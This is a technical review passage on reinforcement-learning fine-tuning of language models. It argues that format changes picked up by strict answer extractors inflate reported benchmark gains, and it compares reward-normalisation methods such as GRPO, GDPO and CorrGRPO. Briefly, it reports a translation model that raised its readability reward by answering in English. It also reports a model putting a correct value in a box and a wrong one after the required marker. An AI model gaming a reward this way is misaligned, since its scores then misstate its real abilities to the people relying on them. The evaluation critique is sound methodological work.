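One comparison of Qwen2.5-7B before and after training uses 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model names option B in an ordinary closing sentence, while the trained model puts the letter B in an answer box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the trained model correct. Over all 500 questions, the gain measured with this extractor is 30.6 points. Fixing the extractor reduces the gain to 9.8 points, so the other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, come from the change of format.

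Even the 9.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses and 7 of the trained model's. An extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math project, which also looks for option letters elsewhere in the text, found the correct answer in 43 of those 56. With that extractor, the gain was 1.0 point. When language models read and graded the responses to 80 of the questions, both the base model and the trained model scored 90%. Training may have barely improved this model's ability to answer these questions.

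Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons, each with one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. They cover four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics the models had trained on. The average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. Format accounted for 82% of the total reported gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 29.5% of those from the base models and 66.9% of those from the trained models contained a box.

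As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown which model wrote them or the correct answers, and a third resolved their disagreements. Based on these readings, 77% of the gain was due to format, with an interval of 70% to 85%. The readings matched the fixed extractor's in 98.6% of the cases where it found an answer. The language models also found answers in many of the responses where the extractor found none. Those answers were more often correct for the trained models, which explains why the format share is slightly lower than the extractor's estimate. No person has checked the readings.

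The 82% figure covers only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed letter and 86% when it did not.

### Where the 82% does not apply

Two extractors that read only boxed answers account for 89% of the reported gain behind the 82% figure. For the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, the share is 56%. Three of the four model pairs start from Qwen models, and these account for nearly all of the gain. Lyu also used new prompts and new outputs, so the 82% figure doesn't apply directly to any published result. The risk is still common, since at least 13 of the 17 results on out-of-domain multiple-choice tests in 18 recent model releases came from programs that extracted answers from generated text.

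On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B trained with the DAPO method, the format share was 2%, with an interval of −19% to 20%. The base model already boxed 99% of its answers when asked to. Without that request, the trained model boxed only 15%, so training had added few boxed answers. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% for this pair of base and trained models would restrict the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. But this pair also differs from the others in its training method, so size may not explain the low share.

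The format gain also nearly vanishes on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where the answers are numbers or expressions. Both the base and the trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read. In the comparisons with a clear gain, all on Qwen pairs, the average gain was 9.7 points with the box-reading extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor, so the improvement was in correct answers rather than layout.

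For the smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, there is no estimate of how much of the gain comes from format. The base model reached the 2,048-token limit on 98.7% of the out-of-domain multiple-choice items, and the fixed extractor found an answer in only 6.7% of its outputs. It stated an answer too rarely for its accuracy to be compared fairly with another model's.

In a pilot with a different prompt, the format share for one Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 31%, compared with 86% to 88% under the two main prompts. The base model stated no readable answer in 45% of its pilot responses, compared with 24% for the trained model. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the gain not counted as format therefore came from stating an answer at all, which raises the question of whether that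 should count as format too. Stating an answer more often is useful to someone who needs one, but it isn't evidence of better knowledge or reasoning.

A fixed extractor can also make accuracy appear to fall when the answer format changes. In a 100-question pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed extractor showed a 19-point loss because the trained model had started putting its answers in places the extractor didn't search. On the same outputs, one box-reading extractor showed no change and another showed a 5-point gain.

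### Small instruction-tuned models

Chang and colleagues trained four small instruction-tuned models with GRPO on GSM8K for 100 steps and asked them to write the final number after four hash signs. Their strict extractor reads only the number after the signs. Their lenient extractor also reads that number, but uses the last number in the response if no number follows the signs. The table gives results from one seed per model.

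| Model | Strict accuracy, before and after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1% to 75.4% | 64.3 points | 4.6 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2% to 41.5% | 31.3 points | 5.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7% to 91.6% | 13.9 points | −0.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6% to 85.4% | 19.8 points | 4.1 points |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, format accounts for about 93% of the gain in strict score. Rewording the request achieved much of that gain without training. It raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, and the gain from training then fell to 20.1 points. The gain in lenient score hardly changed, at 3.9 points.

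The unfamiliar hash signs seem to be the main cause of the large strict gain. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers in any layout, the same model's strict gain fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points, averaged over three seeds. When they asked for a box instead of hash signs and rewarded that, the strict gain was 6.9 points. This fits Lyu's result on MATH-500 and GSM8K: a format gain is possible only when the starting model often gets the layout wrong.

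Two people also judged a sample of the responses and put the 1.5-billion-parameter model's improvement between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how one counts the unclear cases. The sample was too small to show that the model improved at all, since the 95% interval runs from −27 to +30 points. But the strict gain exceeded the human estimate by at least 34 points even at the bottom of its interval.

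Learning one layout can make a model worse at using another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used hash signs in 95% of its responses when asked to. After training with boxed answers, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five seeds and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Those four models mostly kept using boxes. Scoring them with a strict extractor that accepts only hash signs would show a large drop in accuracy, even if the boxed answers were right.

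A required marker can also change the answer. In 67 of its 500 responses on MATH-500, a model trained to use the hash signs put the correct value in a box and a wrong one after the signs. In one case it derived −50, then wrote 50. The lenient extractor doesn't solve this problem, because it uses the number after the signs whenever there is one.

### Rewarding only the format

Scoring stored outputs twice measures how layout affects a finished model's score. To measure how much accuracy can improve without any reward for correct answers, a model can be trained with a reward for layout alone. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran this control on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 100 problems and 300 GRPO steps. The model had to filter and transform a range of integers, then report a result such as the sum or median.

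One control rewarded any response that stated an explicit final answer within 4,352 tokens. Another decided the reward for each response by a coin toss. In evaluation, the extractor used the answer line if there was one, then a boxed answer, and otherwise the last integer in the response. The sampled scores use temperature 1 and eight responses per problem.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy on GSM8K |
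|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 88.0% |
| Correct answer | 78.7% | 77.1% | 92.7% |
| Format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 93.2% |
| Random | 47.7% | 33.6% | 85.0% |

The two controls had one seed each. For the correctness reward, the first column shows the result for the matching seed, and the other two columns show averages over three seeds.

How much of an accuracy gain format seems to explain depends on the test and the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the format reward explained none of the 11.4-point gain on the main task. With sampled answers, it produced a gain of 17.8 points, about half of the 34.6 points gained with the correctness reward. On GSM8K, it did as well as the correctness reward.

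Making answers easier to find probably explains only part of the gain in sampled accuracy. Format training raised the share of sampled responses with an explicit answer from 77% to 99%. If all of those additional responses had scored zero before and were now correct as often as the rest, accuracy would have risen by about 13 points, but it rose by 17.8. Training may also have made the model's sampling less erratic, since the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy shrank from 25 points to 3.

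The 3.6-point greedy loss is uncertain because it amounts to 11 of the 300 test problems, and running the same model on a different machine changed greedy accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The correctness reward's 15-point lead over the format reward is much larger than this variation.

Chaudhry also caught an extraction error before training. The first extractor accepted only an exact answer line and rejected common variations, such as an answer in bold type. It marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong among the 49,600 responses used to sort problems by difficulty. The model had correctly answered nearly a quarter of the problems classed as hard, but in a layout the extractor rejected. An extractor that is too strict can distort the choice of training problems as well as the final score.

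### Gains from rewards that ignore the answer

Lyu cites two findings from 2025 in which a format reward recovered much of the improvement from a correctness reward. In the one by Shao and colleagues, described earlier, rewarding a non-empty box gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about half the MATH-500 gain that rewarding correct answers did. That gain isn't necessarily a format gain in Lyu's sense, because a format reward can also change how the model works through a problem.

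Other results from the same experiments suggest that training does more than move answers into boxes. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, and rewards for matching a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1. Shao and colleagues found that before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, which the model wrote as part of its reasoning but could not run. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training, at least about 90% contained code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about 8 points.

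In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. They attribute much of the improvement to format correction, both for the full set and for some single problems, but found that other single problems improved accuracy by more than format correction did. Encouraging more varied output, with no reward at all, raised accuracy by 27.4 points. A large gain on this model is therefore poor evidence that the training problems taught it mathematics.

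Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so the usual limits clip only its decreases. Random rewards can then make common habits more common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its objection is that the clipping effect is too small to carry a useful signal, and that stronger models outside the Qwen family can also improve.

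Another explanation is that the model has already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the training data it used is not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but this doesn't rule out exposure to the test problems.

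Accuracy gains also depend on the starting model and the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. So a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, and some random updates can reinforce it, even though the reward is unrelated to correctness.

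Chaudhry's random-reward run lost 19.6 points. It made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The loss is compatible with the clipping explanation, but the model and the task were also different, and a single run isn't enough to separate these causes.

### A procedure for measuring the gain

Measuring a gain properly starts with measuring the model accurately before training. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, had underestimated how well their starting models performed. They also argued that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a better prompt, since prompting requires no training. The following steps would catch most of the problems described above.

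1. Test the untrained model with several wordings of the request and with a worked example. Use the best result as the baseline, and record how often the extractor finds an answer.
2. Use separate programs for the reward and the final measurement. Store every test response from both models, and name the extractor behind each published score.
3. Score the stored responses again with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer, using the same rules for both models. This needs no further training and no graphics processor. Lyu pools a comparison only if the extractor finds answers in at least half of each model's responses, at rates within 20 points of each other.
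4. Ask people to read a sample of responses, especially those on which the extractors disagree or find nothing. They should not know which model wrote each response.
5. Train a control on the format reward alone, with the same prompts and number of steps, and repeat both runs with several seeds. Include a model from outside the Qwen family.
6. Report greedy and sampled accuracy separately, with the temperature and the number of samples.
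7. Report how many responses hit the token limit, and recalculate the gain with those responses counted as right for one model and wrong for the other. In Chaudhry's experiment, the correctness reward gained 11.5 points on average over three seeds, and the least favourable count still leaves 7.2. On a harder test set, where 47.5% of the trained models' responses hit the limit, the possible result runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 53.

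## Should rewards be normalised before or after they are added?

GRPO adds up each rollout's rewards and then standardises the totals within the group. Several methods published since 2025 instead standardise each reward separately and then add the results, because GRPO discards information about which rewards a rollout earned. But standardising each reward also changes how much it counts, sometimes giving more weight to an easy reward.

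### Different rewards, same advantage

Liu and colleagues make the argument with an example of two rollouts and two rewards, each reward being 0 or 1. In the table, (1, 0) stands for a correct answer in the wrong format. The last column shows the advantages under their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), before its final rescaling.

| Rewards of the two rollouts | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
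|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO treats a rollout that beats its rival on both rewards exactly like one that beats it on a single reward. Liu and colleagues argue that winning on both should produce a stronger update, and under GDPO it does. (The figures are 0.71 and not 1 because the team divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation. The examples below divide by $G$, as earlier ones did.)

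Part of this loss would occur even with a single reward, because standardising removes the size of the gap between two scores, as in the earlier two-answer example. Adding the rewards causes the other part, which is the tie between a correct untagged answer and a wrong tagged one, as in the group of four. GDPO does not break that tie in the table's last row, and it is worse at breaking such ties than its developers suggest.

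### The three steps of GDPO

For each reward $k$, the trainer first standardises the rewards within the group:

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \operatorname{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\operatorname{std}(r^{(k)})}.$$

A reward that is the same for every rollout contributes 0. The trainer then adds the results, using weights if the developer wants them:

$$A_i = w_1 A_i^{(1)} + \dots + w_n A_i^{(n)}.$$

Finally, it standardises these sums over the whole batch of questions. The advantages in each group already add up to zero, so with equal-sized groups this step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. The step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

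When most groups have no signal, the batch step also strengthens the signal from the rest. If a single reward varies in only 10% of groups, the standard deviation over the batch is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, so the advantages in those groups become about three times as large.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that GDPO can be turned on with one setting in Hugging Face's training library, and calls the method essential when rewards have very different scales or variances.

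Written out in full, GDPO's advantage before the batch step is

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,\big(r_i^{(k)} - \bar r^{(k)}\big),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group. This is still a weighted sum of rewards, but the effective weight is now $w_k/\sigma_k$, which changes from question to question. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* makes the same point, describing GDPO as "implicit reward weighting" and arguing that the gradients of conflicting rewards can still interfere. The practical question is whether dividing by $\sigma_k$ gives better weights than the developer's own.

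### MO-GRPO did the first two steps in 2025

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed standardising each reward within the group before adding them, because they were worried about differences in scale rather than lost distinctions. When rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and GRPO's advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and training mostly follows the reward that varies more. Standardising first makes both correlations $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, or $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ uncorrelated rewards. If the rewards are correlated with each other, their influence also depends on those correlations.

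Standardising each reward separately also means that multiplying one reward by ten, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the ranking of the rollouts, whereas under GRPO the multiplication can change it.

The clearest demonstration is a Japanese translation task with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example from Ichihara and colleagues, the model avoids difficult Japanese words by answering in English. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's, it preferred the GRPO model's in 35.6% of comparisons and the MO-GRPO model's in 68.8%.

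Repairing the reward worked about as well as switching to MO-GRPO. In the Chinese version of the task, the same Llama model wrote something other than Chinese in 68.7% of outputs after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the GRPO figure dropped to 1.2%, and the judge's preference for the GRPO model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. For MO-GRPO, the preference was 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it.

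Equal influence can also mean that training achieves very little. On a general instruction task, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long responses with a reward for matching the length of a reference text. With MO-GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's reward model score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised the reward model score to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. The team considers staying close to the starting model the right outcome when two rewards conflict, though a developer who wanted the model to improve might disagree.

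GDPO adds the batch step to this method. It also weights the standardised rewards, which Ichihara and colleagues had left to future work. Liu and colleagues also tested GDPO on tasks with checkable answers, and they attributed its benefit to preserving distinctions that GRPO loses.

### One correct answer without tags, seven wrong answers with them

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one correct answer without tags and seven wrong answers with tags. This could easily happen on a hard question once a model has learned the format. Every rollout has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero.

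GDPO gives the same result. For accuracy, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. For format, the correct rollout gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, so every rollout's two advantages add up to zero. The batch step only rescales these sums, so they stay at zero.

With two equally weighted binary rewards, GDPO never recovers a signal from a group in which GRPO has none. GRPO has no signal when every rollout in the group has the same total reward. If the totals are all 0 or all 2, neither reward varies, so GDPO has no signal either. If they are all 1, each rollout has earned exactly one of the two rewards, so its two standardised values are equal and opposite and cancel when added.

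Rewards can cancel out even when they are normalised before they are added, which Liu and colleagues overlook in one of their examples. They take three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. The standardised values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, so they add up to zero for every rollout.

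Unequal weights solve the problem under either method. If accuracy has double weight, the correct rollout in the group of eight gets +2.65 under both GRPO and GDPO (before GDPO's batch step). With three or more rewards, GDPO can also give a signal when GRPO gives none. Suppose that, of four rollouts, two earn only the first of three rewards, one earns only the second and one earns only the third. GRPO gives all four zero, while GDPO gives −0.15 to the two that earned the first reward and +0.15 to the others.

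### When GDPO does break the tie

GDPO can score a correct untagged answer differently from a wrong tagged one, unless every rollout in the group has the same total reward. It divides each reward by its standard deviation in the group, which is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a binary reward that a share $p$ of the group earns. Earning the reward therefore raises a rollout's score by $1/\sigma$, which is 2.0 when half the group succeeds and 3.0 when one rollout in eight succeeds or one in eight fails. With equal weights, GDPO ranks the correct untagged answer above the wrong tagged one only if the group's accuracy is further from 50% than its format compliance.

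The table shows two groups of eight rollouts. In the group where correct answers are rare, one rollout is correct and untagged, six are wrong and tagged, and one is wrong and untagged. In the group where missing tags are rare, three are correct and tagged, one is correct and untagged, and four are wrong and tagged. GDPO's figures are again from before the batch step.

| Group | Rollout | GRPO | GDPO |
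|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rare | Correct, untagged | +0.38 | +0.91 |
| | Wrong, tagged | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| | Wrong, untagged | −2.65 | −2.11 |
| Missing tags rare | Correct, tagged | +1.29 | +1.38 |
| | Correct, untagged | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| | Wrong, tagged | −0.77 | −0.62 |

GDPO does what a developer would want when correct answers are rare, but when missing tags are rare, it penalises the correct untagged answer more than twice as heavily as the wrong tagged ones. Format compliance in that group is 87.5%, so the one failure gets −2.65 for format and only +1 for being correct. With an accuracy weight above about 1.5, the correct untagged answer would score higher than the wrong tagged ones. In a group of 64 with one missing tag and half the answers correct, the weight would have to be above 4.

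Liu and colleagues complain in a summary for ICML 2026 that GRPO can give the same score to an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one. GDPO often gives them different scores, but the success rates in the group determine which one scores higher.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with four rollouts and graded rewards. Format is nearly saturated in their example, so GDPO ranks a less correct rollout above a more correct one, while GRPO ranks them equally. In an example by He and colleagues, one reward has nearly converged and differs from its mean by only 0.05. Standardising turns that difference into 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real difference in the other reward, so GDPO reverses a ranking that GRPO gets right. A binary format reward is a little different, because a missing tag is a real failure rather than noise, and the only problem is that the reward gets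 too much weight.

Over a whole batch, a saturated reward matters less than these single groups suggest, because it doesn't vary in most groups. Suppose accuracy is 50% on every question and format compliance is 98%. Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, accuracy contributes about 13 times as much variance as format, whatever the group size. Under GDPO, each reward contributes the same variance in every group where it varies, so an almost saturated format reward has more influence when groups are larger. With groups of eight, accuracy varies in 99% of groups and format in 15%, so accuracy contributes about seven times as much variance over the batch. With groups of 64, format varies in 73% of groups, and accuracy contributes only 1.4 times as much.

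### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four rollouts per question. They tested the trained models on version 3 of the Berkeley function-calling benchmark (BFCL) and reported averages over five runs. One variant of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and measure | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | GDPO |
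|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| 1.5B, format compliance | 4.7% | 76.3% | 0% | 80.7% |
| 3B, accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | not tested | 40.9% |
| 3B, format compliance | 58.4% | 81.6% | not tested | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on every measure, though only slightly on the larger model. The paper gives no spread for these averages. Its training curves show that GDPO runs varied more in how many steps they needed to learn the format.

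The comparison between GRPO and GDPO changes the relative weight of the rewards as well as when they are normalised. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, six times the range of the format reward, so it dominates GRPO's sum. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale, so part of its improvement over GRPO may come from giving format more weight. A run of GRPO with the correctness reward divided by six would have tested this.

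The reward ranges may also explain the 0% format compliance. In a group of four where only format varies and one rollout complies, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +1.73. In a group where only correctness varies, with two perfect calls and two completely wrong ones, it gives each perfect call +1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, these advantages become +0.75 and +3, which makes the format signal about seven times weaker relative to the correctness signal. At the untrained model's compliance rate, only about 18% of groups of four would contain both compliant and non-compliant rollouts.

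The accuracy gain is harder to attribute to format. The run with 0% format compliance still scored 29.3% for accuracy, so calls can evidently be scored as correct on this benchmark without following the required format.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same training task and tested on the fourth version of the benchmark. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8% with GDPO and 32.6% with GRPO, but the 3-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% with GDPO and 36.3% with GRPO. Each figure averages four evaluation runs, which reduces the noise in testing but not the variation between training runs. On this evidence, GDPO probably helps the smaller model, but its effect on the larger one is unclear.

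### Mathematics with a length limit

The mathematics experiments are a cleaner test because both rewards are 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per question. The averages below cover five benchmarks, including the AIME competition problems.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
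|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Average accuracy | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| | AIME | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Average accuracy | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| | AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average accuracy | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% |
| | AIME | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. The improvement was substantial for the smallest model but averaged under one point for the other two. The results include no repeated runs, and because AIME has only 30 problems, the larger models' gains of 2.3 and 2.9 points on it each amount to less than one problem.

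On AIME, which had the hardest problems, all three models scored lower after training with either method than before it. The length limit is the obvious reason. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went over 4,000 tokens in 91.5% of its AIME responses, compared with 10.8% after GRPO and 6.5% after GDPO. GDPO shortened the responses more and lost less accuracy. The next section describes how changing the weights, or giving the length reward only for correct answers, altered the trade-off between length and accuracy.

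The training curves of the 1.5-billion-parameter model follow the familiar pattern with both methods, as the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered further under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. Since the two rewards have the same range, rescaling the units can't explain the difference. GDPO gives more weight to the rare responses that break the length limit, which fits its tighter control of length, but it is less clear why that should also help accuracy.

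### Code and image captions

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on coding with a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When the team added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the difference in pass rates almost disappeared, ranging from −0.3 to +0.7 points, but GDPO did better on the secondary objectives. Its error rate was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower, and its programs exceeded the length limit 2.7 to 4.1 points less often.

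The largest effect comes from image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, on three graded rewards between 0 and 1: the share of the caption's claims that are correct and point to something visible, coverage of a reference caption, and quality of language. On a benchmark of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before this training and 52.0 after training with decoupled normalisation, which normalises each reward before adding them. Adding the rewards first, with nothing else changed, gave a score of 38.0. The three models ranked in the same order on two other captioning benchmarks.

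Ye and colleagues attribute this to the information lost in the sum, and prove that once the other rollouts in a group are fixed, GRPO's advantage for a rollout depends only on its total reward. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish that the lost information caused the fall. The three rewards share a range but may vary by very different amounts, so the summed run could have been optimising just one of them. The summed model's captions were also short, at 96 tokens compared with 131 before training and 203 with decoupling. Giving the rewards fixed weights that equalise their spreads would separate the two explanations.

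### Changing only the denominator

The method in *CorrGRPO*, from September 2026, keeps GRPO's order of adding first. GRPO's denominator is the square root of the sum of all the covariances between rewards, so a reward with a large spread dominates it. In the paper's example with three rewards, one of them supplies 91% of that sum. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which has no units:

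$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}}}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group. The sum excludes rewards that don't vary. The numerator is the same as GRPO's, so the developer's weights keep their meaning.

All rollouts in a group share this denominator, so the change multiplies their advantages by the same positive number. It can't alter the ranking or break a tie, and the group of eight still gets eight zeros. Each group's gradient keeps its direction, and the change affects only how much each question influences the batch. If only one reward varies, the denominator is 1 because the reward's correlation with itself is 1, and the formula becomes GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

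The paper compares the methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models, using seven rewards, including ones for correct syntax, speed, passing all tests and resembling a reference program. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four coding benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
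| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO nearly tie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. CorrGRPO has the highest average at every size, but the scores are consistent with one answer per problem on about 1,070 problems, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of up to about 2 points. CorrGRPO's 4.2-point lead over GRPO at 7 billion parameters is the only one clearly larger than that error, and it seems to come from a single run per method.

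The improvement may also come simply from smaller updates. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which can't exceed 0.75 because the weighted rewards add up to at most 1.5. CorrGRPO's denominator is at least 1 when the varying rewards are positively correlated. Its advantages are then smaller overall than GRPO's, which makes any KL penalty relatively stronger. The paper finds that policies often stayed more varied for longer under CorrGRPO and suggests that this helped them explore. Running GRPO with all its advantages scaled down by a constant factor would show how much of the benefit comes from smaller updates.

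Combining GDPO with a correlation-based denominator did not help. The combination averaged 48.21% at 7 billion parameters, compared with 48.88% for GDPO alone. The small difference is unsurprising, because the new denominator rescales the whole batch by one factor at that stage.

### Problems that separate standardisation does not solve

*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with one to six checkable constraints, such as a required ending or a list of forbidden words. The reward is the share of constraints that a response satisfies. The paper describes three faults in GRPO's standardisation.

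Standardising rewards within a group has three faults. First, it amplifies small differences. If seven responses satisfy all five constraints and one satisfies four, that one gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed all five. Second, it removes the overall level of reward, so a group with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 can have the same advantages as a group with rewards of 0 and 0.2. Third, a group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal, whether its responses are all perfect or all useless.

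Applying GDPO with each constraint as a separate reward would not fix any of these problems. The only response to fail a constraint would still get −2.65 for it, the means would still cancel, and a constraint on which every response got the same result would still contribute nothing.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues add a second advantage that compares each response with a fixed standard of satisfying half the constraints. They limit the size of both advantages and combine them, giving the second 20% of the weight. With four constraints, each response then gets about +0.23 instead of 0 if the whole group satisfies all of them, and about −0.37 if the whole group satisfies none. The limit reduces a standardised value of −2.65 to −1.94, so a lone failure still counts heavily. They also sample each group at several temperatures to make its responses more varied.

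The results support parts of the method more than the whole. The figures below give the share of IFEval benchmark prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint, with groups of eight.

| Training method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.1% | 46.8% |
| GRPO | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Fixed standard only | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| Limited advantages only | 65.8% | 61.3% |
| Full method | 64.1% | 59.8% |

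On both models, each of the two components did better alone than in the full method. Varying the temperature helped more with groups of four, which are more often uniform when untreated. On Llama, it raised the same score from 55.0% to 58.4%. The differences are only a few points and the paper reports no repeated runs, so they don't establish which component is better.

### Are more distinct advantages better?

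Liu and colleagues support their explanation by counting how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces many more than GRPO, and the gap grows with the number of rollouts or rewards. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO adds only a few.

The number of distinct advantages is a poor guide to how much the model learns. A developer could make nearly every advantage distinct by adding a tiny random number to each reward, but this would teach the model nothing. Weighting the two rewards 1.0 and 0.9 also separates a correct untagged answer from a wrong tagged one, without a new algorithm.

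Having more distinct advantages didn't consistently lead to better results in the experiments either. GRPO without the standard deviation has slightly more of them than ordinary GRPO, but in tool calling it was less accurate and ended with 0% format compliance. In coding, adding a third reward should have increased GDPO's benefit, but its lead in pass rates nearly disappeared. CorrGRPO had the best coding averages even though, with two rollouts and two binary rewards, it produces no more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO. It gives ±0.5 whether the rollouts differ on one reward or both, because two perfectly correlated rewards double both the numerator and the denominator.

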